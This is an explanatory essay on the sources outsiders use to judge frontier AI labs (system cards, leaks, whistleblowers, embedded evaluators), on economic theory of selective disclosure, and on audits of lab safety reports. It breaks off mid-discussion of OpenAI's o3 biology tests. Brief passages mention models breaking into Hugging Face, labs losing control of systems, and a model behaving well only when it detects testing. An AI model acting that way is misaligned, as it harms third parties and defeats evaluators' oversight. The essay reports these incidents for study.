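# Official reports, leaks and independent measurement as sources on frontier AI

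## What outsiders can learn about a frontier AI lab, and from whom

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. The cutoff for "frontier" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Few companies qualify, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts.

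Most people interested in these models can't see inside the companies. They rely on what the companies publish, on leaks and whistleblowers, and on tests that other people run.

### From training to release

Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then add other software, such as a chat interface and content filters, to turn the model (e.g. GPT-5) into a usable system (e.g. ChatGPT).

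Deploying a model means putting it to use, and a lab can do that for its own staff long before it offers the model to customers. An internal model is one that a lab has trained and may be using, but has not released to the public. Two papers define internal use differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as use exclusively within the organization that built the system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. If a lab had to report its internal use under the narrower definition, it could leave out a public model that also writes its training code.

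Labs usually keep a model internal because they have not finished testing it. They may also do so for competitive reasons. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a lab has little reason to sell its rivals a model that speeds up research. Sometimes a lab thinks the model is too dangerous to release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but had no plan to release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities, and instead gave access to selected partners. Lab staff may also use versions that lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request.

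This matters to outsiders because the risks begin before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model can itself pursue goals nobody intended. A test just before release comes too late to address these risks. Outsiders also learn less about internal models. Users, researchers, reporters and competitors all examine a released model, but information about an internal one comes out only when the company chooses, according to Kwon and Casper, or through leaks and whistleblowers.

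### Who supplies the information

An official channel is anything a lab publishes in its own name, including blog posts, incident reports, securities filings and, most importantly, system cards. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Its writers can in principle draw on everything the lab knows, but they work for a company that wants to reassure customers and regulators and tell its rivals as little as possible. System cards also have no fixed format. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) distinguishes model cards, which describe a model, from system cards, which describe the assembled product, and evaluation reports, which document a particular test, but in practice labs mix them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered a product that routes requests among several models, but its main evaluations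 concerned only some of those models. A reader who misses that may credit the whole product with results from one part of it.

Brundage and colleagues describe self-reporting as companies "checking their own homework" and note its poor record in other industries. Their criticism is fair, but once a lab publishes a claim, other people can at least hold the lab to it.

A leak is inside information that becomes public without the lab's approval, either by accident or through an unnamed source. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article on security at AI companies, reports that a misconfigured content management system made information about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview public earlier than the company had intended. Nobody chooses what to release in an accidental leak, which counts in its favor, but the material is usually a fragment and may be a draft. An unnamed source is harder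 to judge, because they may know one team's work well and the rest of the company only by rumor. They may be talking to warn the public or to help a friend raise money, and readers seldom learn which. Theft is different from a leak because the thief may not publish anything. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 learned how its researchers design models, but those details did not become public.

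A whistleblower is a current or former insider who tells the public, a regulator or another outside body about wrongdoing or danger. Whistleblowers know what their jobs let them see, and after they leave, their knowledge quickly goes out of date. They may hope to change the company's conduct or clear their own names. They also risk losing their careers and a good deal of money, so legal protection affects how many come forward. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted in September 2025, protects certain employees who report, while New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, contained no such protection as of January 2026.

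Independent measurement is a test or estimate made by someone the lab does not control. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do this work, as do universities and government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products open to anyone, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a lab's own tests or whether the lab withheld bad results.

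Some testers get access earlier, but sources differ on how much earlier. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, and it lists deception and offensive hacking among the subjects of outside tests on GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers in the industry often received only the final version, shortly before release, which was too late to catch problems like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two accounts are compatible, because a version can be early relative to the release date but still come late in training.

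Independent testers have interests too. Their reputations depend on findings that hold up, and they need the labs' goodwill to get access to the next model. METR has been unusually open about this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, and in return METR let any of them drop out without public notice. METR also wrote that it had held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but readers should know that it was selective about which criticisms it published.

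An embedded evaluator is an outsider to whom a lab gives almost the same access as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working under this new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

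OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model and may not publish results about it. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it hopes for broader access in a second round in early 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but complained that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He also quotes a condition in Apollo's terms that bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo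 can establish it independently.

### Reliability and coverage

A source is reliable if what it reports is true, and it has good coverage if it leaves little unreported. Sources often have one of these strengths without the other. For example, every number in a system card can be correct even though the lab omitted the test that went badly, and a leak can reveal a model that nobody outside the lab knew about but get its abilities wrong.

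Coverage is easier to measure than accuracy. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a check of 100 model cards for various categories of information. Technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of the cards, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. A count like this cannot show whether the included sections are accurate.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a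 figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

So the public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, and it would be unfair to call it false. But it left out Anthropic's uncertainty, and a reader who took it as a firm ceiling would have been more confident than Anthropic was. This was mainly a gap in coverage, though it had some bearing on the verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

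### Four ways an official account can fall short

Sometimes a lab cannot tell outsiders the answer because it does not know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were about as unsure as METR what to make of it, so more openness would not have settled the question. A lab may also be unaware of an event, such as a model's misbehavior during a test. The discovery lag is the time between an event and the lab learning of it.

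A lab may also withhold what it knows. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab might not disclose how much its models do without human review because doing so could attract regulators' attention. The public may lose little when a lab keeps a training method secret to protect its business, but would want to know if oversight were missing.

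A lab may also tell the public what it knows late, and the time this takes is the disclosure lag. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, anyone who judged the state of AI from public announcements was relying on outdated information. A legal deadline can shorten the disclosure lag, but not the discovery lag, which is the time a lab takes to notice something in the first place.

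Labs also make some claims in a form that outsiders cannot check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine learning conference, examines published claims likely to influence governance or purchasing, such as the claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. It finds that these claims are hardest to reproduce when the most depends on them. Outside review only partly solves the problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this and to describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, but they still cannot check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence.

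When a lab's document omits something, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab doesn't know it or chose not to disclose it. The AI Research Center recommends a remedy that requires little effort. A lab can name the category of information it is withholding, give the reason, and state whether it ran a test and kept the result private or never ran the test.

### Who asks, and about what

Forecasters mostly want to know what the best models can do and how soon more capable ones will follow. The most useful evidence is often dull. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs disclose what share of their day-to-day computing goes to internal models, since a shift toward internal use can be a sign that AI is taking over more of the research.

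Legislators tend to ask about incidents and safety. In September 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives held a briefing on cases in which AI developers had lost control of their systems. It met with two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as the evaluator METR and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. This was a better range of sources than most readers use.

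Regulators can require labs to disclose some information. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of serious incidents within 15 days; the RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Kwon and Casper note that under both laws, the regulator receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. They also note that an agency can't ask about an internal system unless it already knows the system exists.

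Journalists look for incidents and for gaps between what a company says and what its staff say, and leaks usually reach everyone else through them. Researchers want to know whether a safety method works well enough to build on, so a claim they can't check is of little use to them, even if it is true. Investors, insurers and business customers have similar questions, and they have money at stake.

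Some of these questions are easier to answer from outside than others. Anyone with an account and a budget can test what a released model does, although Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the speed of releases are making this difficult even for specialists. Safety is harder to assess because it depends on the company's internal monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Nearly all the direct evidence about the pace of a lab's internal research is held within the lab.

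## What theory says about sources that choose what to reveal

When a lab holds nearly all the evidence on a question, outsiders have to decide how much to trust what it publishes. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with salesmen, company managers and share prices in mind. Much of their work applies to AI labs, although some of their assumptions fit labs badly.

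### How far one report should move a belief

The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is safe with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The lab then publishes a favorable safety report. The reader estimates that the probability of such a report is 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.6 if it is unsafe, because the lab might miss the problem or play it down. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.6, or about 1.6. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio and gets about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

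Now suppose the reader sees the result of an outside test instead. A safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, so a pass is 4.5 times as likely if the model is safe. A pass therefore raises the odds that the model is safe to 18 to 1, a probability of about 0.95.

| Evidence | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Belief in safety afterwards (from 0.80) |
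|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable lab report | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Unfavorable lab report | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Outside test passed | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Outside test failed | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A safe model is slightly more likely to get a good report from its own lab than to pass the outside test. The test is still much stronger evidence, because an unsafe model would probably fail it. If the reader thought the lab would publish a favorable report with probability 0.95 whether or not the model was safe, the report would provide no evidence of safety, even if every word were accurate.

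The same arithmetic applies to leaks. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a lab has a hidden problem. If the problem exists, a leak about it appears with probability 0.3. If it does not, a leak appears anyway with probability 0.05, because people misunderstand things and pass on rumors. A leak raises the reader's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, but the absence of a leak lowers it only to 0.16, because most real problems in this example never leak.

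That would change if staff nearly always talked. If a real problem leaked with probability 0.9, the absence of a leak would lower the reader's belief in a problem to 0.03. How much anyone can infer from silence depends on how likely the source was to speak. One benefit of legal deadlines for incident reports is that silence becomes more reassuring once the deadline has passed, provided the lab would have noticed any incident and the law covers it.

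### True statements from an interested party

Filtered evidence is true information from a source that chooses what to reveal. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have than empty ones. Ignoring this fact seems wrong, but if the listener simply accepts each such fact, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make them believe almost anything.

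Yudkowsky answers that the listener has to take into account both that the box has a blue stamp and that a person with a certain way of choosing what to mention chose to mention it.

He illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favors heads starts at 0.5, and it could now be almost anything:

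- If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, it rises to 0.89.
- If the speaker's rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it falls to 0.06.
- If the speaker always picks three heads to report whenever there are at least three, it rises only to 0.59, because even a coin that favors tails gives three or more heads in ten flips about 70 percent of the time.

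A lab that publishes a handful of test results is much like the person with the coin. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each safety test has a more than 99 percent chance of passing at least five out of twenty. If the lab had named five tests in advance, the same model would have had a 3 percent chance of passing them all. To judge whether five published passes are strong evidence or almost none, the reader needs to know how many tests the lab ran and when it chose which ones to report.

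A source's choice to speak at all matters too. In the Monty Hall problem, which Yudkowsky also discusses, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find money behind it. The host then opens another door, revealing an empty room. The contestant sees the same thing whichever rule the host follows, but the best choice depends on that rule. If the host always opens a door to an empty room, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching guarantees a loss.

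Evidence from an interested party can still be useful. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing any evidence one dislikes. Someone who knows a dispute well, including the best arguments on their own side, has no reason to assume there is more hidden evidence in their favor just because an opponent makes a good point. Filtered evidence is most dangerous for someone who is new to a subject and hears only one side.

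Courts deal with filtering by hearing both sides, on the theory that someone will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more. Also, a defense lawyer can usually see the prosecution's evidence, but an AI lab's critics often cannot see the lab's, so they may be unable to present facts the lab leaves out.

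### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 two economists argued that, in some circumstances, a source with something to sell will end up revealing everything, so the reader doesn't have to guess how it chooses what to show.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100. The seller knows the exact number and can state it, say something vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller claims at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have made more money by claiming at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

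Economists call this process unravelling, because silence stops being attractive to one group after another. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, goes through it with students who can choose whether to reveal their grade averages, which are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0:

1. At first, only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The rest average 2.9, so that is what people assume about anyone who stays silent.
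2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by revealing their grades. Once they have done so, the silent ones average 2.45.
3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 then do the same, and the average for silence drops again.

This goes on until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain by speaking up.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* about a salesman who knows several facts about a product. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes the salesman would withhold a fact only if it were very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Honesty here doesn't depend on competition or concern for reputation, since Grossman's seller has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again.

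Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. This reasoning applies best to facts of the same kind, such as scores on similar tests. It is a sensible way to read the summary of a system card hundreds of pages long, or a launch announcement's chart comparing models on six benchmarks when dozens exist.

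The argument holds only if the seller knows the facts, disclosure is free, and buyers can check what they hear. Milgrom points out that buyers must even be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." They must also draw the right conclusion from the seller's silence.

### When silence means less

Disclosure often burdens the source, because the information may take work to produce and verify or may help competitors. Smith presents a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which a company pays a fixed cost if it discloses. Suppose a lab has a private safety score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and publishing it harms the lab as much as a 10-point drop in the score readers believe it has. Labs that score below 20 will then keep quiet. Readers will assume that a silent lab scores 10 on average, so a lab with exactly 20 would gain 10 points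 in their estimation by publishing, which would only offset the harm.

If the penalty for publishing rises to 30 points, every lab below 60 keeps quiet, and the silent labs average 30. At 50 points or more, nobody publishes and readers learn nothing from silence. By contrast, Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes Verrecchia's result that more precise information lowers the threshold for publishing, because a company harms itself more by withholding it. If that holds for labs, they should be more willing to withhold a vague internal impression than an exact result, other things being equal.

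In this model, sources always reveal good results and hide only worse ones. That may not hold when they have competitors. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals, such as a company's lower production costs, from good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they could also make. A company has a reason to keep the second kind to itself. Smith also mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a company discloses only moderate results because very good news would provoke an outside party to act against it. A breakthrough in AI research could scare competitors off, show them what is possible or attract regulators' attention. A lab that says nothing about its research may therefore be doing badly or extremely well.

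Another possibility is that the lab has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when it would not help competitors. Publishing an earnings forecast, for example, would affect the share price but not the earnings. In the version of Dye's model that Smith presents, managers may not have the information and cannot prove that they lack it. Managers with bad news benefit from staying silent because investors can't tell them from managers who know nothing.

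The effect can be large. With the same safety scores from 0 to 100, if publication is free and there is a one-in-five chance that a lab never obtained a score, labs that score below 31 will stay silent. Readers will credit every silent lab with 31, so a lab that scored 10 gains 21 points by not publishing. If the chance of having no score is one in two, the threshold rises to 41.

In this model, a source is uninformed only by chance, but a lab can decide not to run a test. If readers are lenient toward labs that have not tested for something, a lab that expects a bad result has a reason not to test. Readers could at least tell when a lab had not tested if labs stated whether they ran a test, as the AI Research Center recommends.

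Finally, readers may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who had to act on whatever the sender provided. The researchers also asked both sides about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence.

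This is an experiment with a simple game, so it can't show how regulators or professional forecasters behave. But it gives some reason for concern about system cards, because their readers seldom get feedback of this kind. A result that a lab withholds usually stays unknown, so readers don't find out that they were too trusting, while labs can watch how the public reacts to each thing they publish or leave out. If readers of the safety scores assumed that a silent lab was average, at 50, every lab below 50 would stay silent. The true average for silent labs would then be 25, so readers would overestimate them by 25 points on average.

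### Claims that readers cannot check

Everything up to this point assumes that sources hide things but do not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Crawford and Sobel modeled what economists call cheap talk, in which the sender can claim anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it. They found that cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides' interests are close enough. The sender's messages then indicate only a range in which the truth lies, and they become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

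Suppose a lab privately knows a safety score from 0 to 100 and wants readers to believe a figure 10 points higher, and readers know this. If readers believed exact scores, the lab would add 10 points to its own, so readers can't trust an exact score. But the lab can still credibly say whether its score is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). Readers who hear "low" will guess 15, and those who hear "high" will guess 65. A lab with a score of 30 would like them to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses. Labs below 30 prefer to say "low" because 15 is closer to the figure they want readers to believe, and labs above 30 prefer "high" because 65 is closer.

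No finer set of messages would work here. If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even this distinction would be uninformative, and readers should ignore what the lab said.

Vague assurances such as "our safeguards are strong" are the closest thing to cheap talk in official channels. Such statements are most believable when the lab wants outsiders to have an accurate picture, as when it warns customers about a fault that would otherwise lead them to use the product wrongly, and least believable when the lab wants to look safe whatever the facts.

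Grossman suggests that when quality is hard to verify, a seller can be believed by offering a warranty on something buyers can observe. For example, a lawyer who can't prove that he is good can charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. In Grossman's model, buyers assume that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. A lab could similarly agree to pay for specified kinds of harm caused by its models. That would be more convincing than a promise that the models are safe, at least for ordinary accidents. It would be much less convincing for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the lab could pay.

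### Leakers also choose

Leaks are selective too, because leakers choose what to pass on and reporters choose what to print. The coin example also applies here. An employee who sends a journalist three alarming messages out of several thousand may be reporting a pattern, or may have searched until they found three.

A complete leaked internal document is closer to Grossman's apples, because the reporter can examine it and may be able to confirm that it is genuine. An unnamed person's account of what happens inside the lab is closer to cheap talk, so its value depends on what that person wants, which the public seldom learns. Readers can usefully ask whether the same person would have leaked the opposite news. Someone angry at a lab would probably leak a failed safety test but not a successful one, while someone who wants to sell shares in the lab might leak only impressive results.

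Even an accidental leak can be one-sided. A website's content management system mostly holds material that staff are preparing to publish, so a leak from it will tend to contain the company's drafts about itself and little about its private doubts.

Unravelling does not apply to leakers. Employees may stay silent because they know nothing or because speaking up can end a career, so silence from a lab's staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The evidence is stronger if many people would know about a problem and have a safe way to report it.

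Leaks and outside tests can also affect what the lab publishes. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied situations with several informed senders. Under some conditions, when senders lose something by concealing or falsifying information, each reveals more if the others do. When they lose something by disclosing information, each reveals less if the others reveal more, and an additional sender can leave the audience worse off. So a lab that would suffer for hiding things might publish more if it expects other sources to reveal information, while a lab that mainly worries about helping its competitors might publish less.

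### Admissions and repeated reports

A statement against interest is an admission that harms the one who makes it. The table of safety reports above shows why it deserves more weight than self-praise. A lab with a safe model would publish an unfavorable report with probability 0.05, and a lab with an unsafe model with probability 0.4. An unfavorable report is therefore eight times as likely if the model is unsafe, and it lowers the reader's probability that the model is safe from 0.8 to 0.33, as a failed outside test would. In this example, the lab is as good a source as an outsider when the news is bad, but a much poorer one when the news is good.

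The same reasoning applies to a lab's opponents. If a campaigner against AI companies reports that a lab's safeguards worked, that is more informative than another report from the same person that they failed.

A lab's interest isn't always clear. When a lab says that its model is too dangerous to release, it gives up sales, but it also tells investors that it has built something powerful. If the temptation to boast raises the probability that a lab with a safe model issues such a warning from 0.05 to 0.2, a warning should lower the reader's belief in safety only to 0.67. A lab also gives up less by admitting facts that are about to come out anyway, for instance because a newspaper has already asked it for comment. Such an admission is still good evidence of the particular fact, but weak evidence of the lab's general honesty. A lab that admits to one problem may still be hiding a worse one.

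Readers can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. In the example of the hidden problem, a leak raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. If a second newspaper publishes the same allegation, a reader who treats it as independent will go up to 0.9, and to 0.98 after a third. But if all three spoke to the same employee, or two of them copied from the other, the probability is still 0.6, because the later articles would have appeared whether or not the allegation was true. If the second newspaper found a different witness, its article deserves additional weight, though perhaps less than the first if both witnesses heard the story from the same colleague.

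Official reports have this problem too. A system card, the blog post that summarizes it and the news articles that quote the post count as one source.

Even an outside test may not be fully independent of the lab's. If the two are independent, a favorable lab report and a passed outside test together raise the belief in safety from 0.8 to 0.97. But if both use similar methods, and any unsafe model that fools the outside tester would also fool the lab, the two results together raise it only to 0.94, and the lab's report adds nothing to the outside test. A model that behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested could fool both in this way. Outside testers are therefore most useful when they use different methods from the lab's.

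### How well AI labs fit these models

Unravelling works best for the abilities of released models. A lab almost certainly knows how its model did on the best-known tests and can easily publish the scores, and customers can run many of the tests themselves. If a lab leaves out a popular test that it reported for its previous model, readers can reasonably suspect that the result was disappointing, unless the test has become too easy to be interesting.

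The theory fits internal models much less well. Outsiders cannot check most claims about them, and publishing the details could help competitors. A lab may also have no clear answer to give, as METR found with the pace of Anthropic's research. A forecaster who takes a lab's silence as a sign of little progress could be badly mistaken.

How much a missing safety test result tells readers depends on whether they know the lab ran the test. If a law or the lab's own published policy requires the test, the lab has little excuse for not knowing the result, and its absence should count heavily against the lab. So should a late or missing system card. If the test is new or optional, a missing result is weaker evidence. Some results are dangerous to publish in full, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard, but the lab can usually still state whether the model passed.

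In these models, everyone also agrees on which news is good. Milgrom's salesman always wants the buyer to think more highly of the product. A lab has several audiences, and evidence that a model can do the work of a skilled hacker might impress an investor and alarm a regulator. To judge which way a lab has slanted a claim, a reader has to work out whom the lab was trying to persuade. A lab may exaggerate an ability in an investor presentation and play down the same ability in testimony to legislators.

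In some ways labs have more reason to be candid than the sellers in these models. Grossman deliberately considered a seller who would never deal with the buyer again, while labs release new models every few months and want people to believe them next time. Smith notes that company managers often disclose bad news, and do so more often than the standard models can explain, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma. He suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits over staying quiet. Labs have similar motives, so what they leave out is not necessarily as bad as it could be.

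In other ways, AI labs have less reason to disclose than the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, who disclose everything because a skeptical buyer would otherwise pay less or buy less. Many of the people who most want information about AI labs, including forecasters, researchers and journalists, are not buying anything, and a lab loses little if they privately assume the worst. Large customers and regulators have more leverage because they can announce in advance that they will treat a missing safety result as a failed test, and refuse to buy or approve the model until they see it.

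## Audits of system cards and other official reports

Several researchers have read labs' official reports line by line and scored them against a checklist, without testing the models themselves. They look for the information an outsider would need to check each report, such as how the lab ran a test and what result would have changed its conclusion.

### How many claims outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-field rubric to test whether someone could reproduce each claim using only the information published with it. Only 21 percent of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

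Most of the others failed because their wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to something the test depended on. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, quotes an example of ambiguous wording from Google DeepMind, which wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of building certain weapons. A reader can't tell how much inconsistent help would have been too much.

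Missing details of a test can matter just as much. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, giving the model one attempt at each task. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Readers need to know how many attempts the model had to make sense of either score.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. It covered so few claims that a different selection could easily have changed the result by ten points. A claim that failed the audit may also still be true.

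Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, another ICML paper, used a larger sample of 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford University's set of standard tests. On a three-point scale, 38 percent of the claims were well supported, 20 percent were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26 percent well supported and 28 percent unsubstantiated. The sample extends well beyond the frontier labs and the scale differs from Chaudhury's, so the 38 percent does not show an improvement on Chaudhury's 21 percent.

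Safety claims are weak, perhaps because one convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, while showing that it can't requires the lab to describe how hard it tried to get the model to do it.

### Tests for biological and chemical weapons

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how model reports describe tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It used STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting these tests. The criteria include whether the report states the number of questions, gives a sample question, compares the model with human experts and explains what result would have indicated danger.

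They applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3 (published on April 16), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 22) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27). Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, and then all three discussed the results. They also invited the labs to object.

| Report | Criteria met at least in part | Something it included | Something it left out |
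|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | How OpenAI had altered a test of laboratory protocols | Margins of error on a virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human experts' scores on the virology test | A sample question from a private bioweapons test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Margins of error on the virology test | Human experts' scores |

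Some of these omissions mattered. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be dangerous. Reed and colleagues looked up the scores of human experts and found that Gemini had beaten them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

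OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same virology score, 59 percent, which wrongly suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators later ran a harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. They published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not mentioning the difference.

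There were seven criteria that none of the three reports met, even in part. All three lacked sample questions, a full account of how the lab had tried to get the best performance out of the model, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have disproved the lab's conclusion.

The labs wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and the researchers who applied the standard had helped create it. They chose these three reports for being among the most detailed available, so other developers would probably have done worse. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed.

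### From a test result to a safety conclusion

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks labs' safety claims, makes the more basic criticism that even when labs publish their results, they usually don't explain why those results show that a model is safe. OpenAI's treatment of o3 and biological weapons is the clearest example.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model crosses the "High" risk threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold, meaning that o3 had not crossed it.

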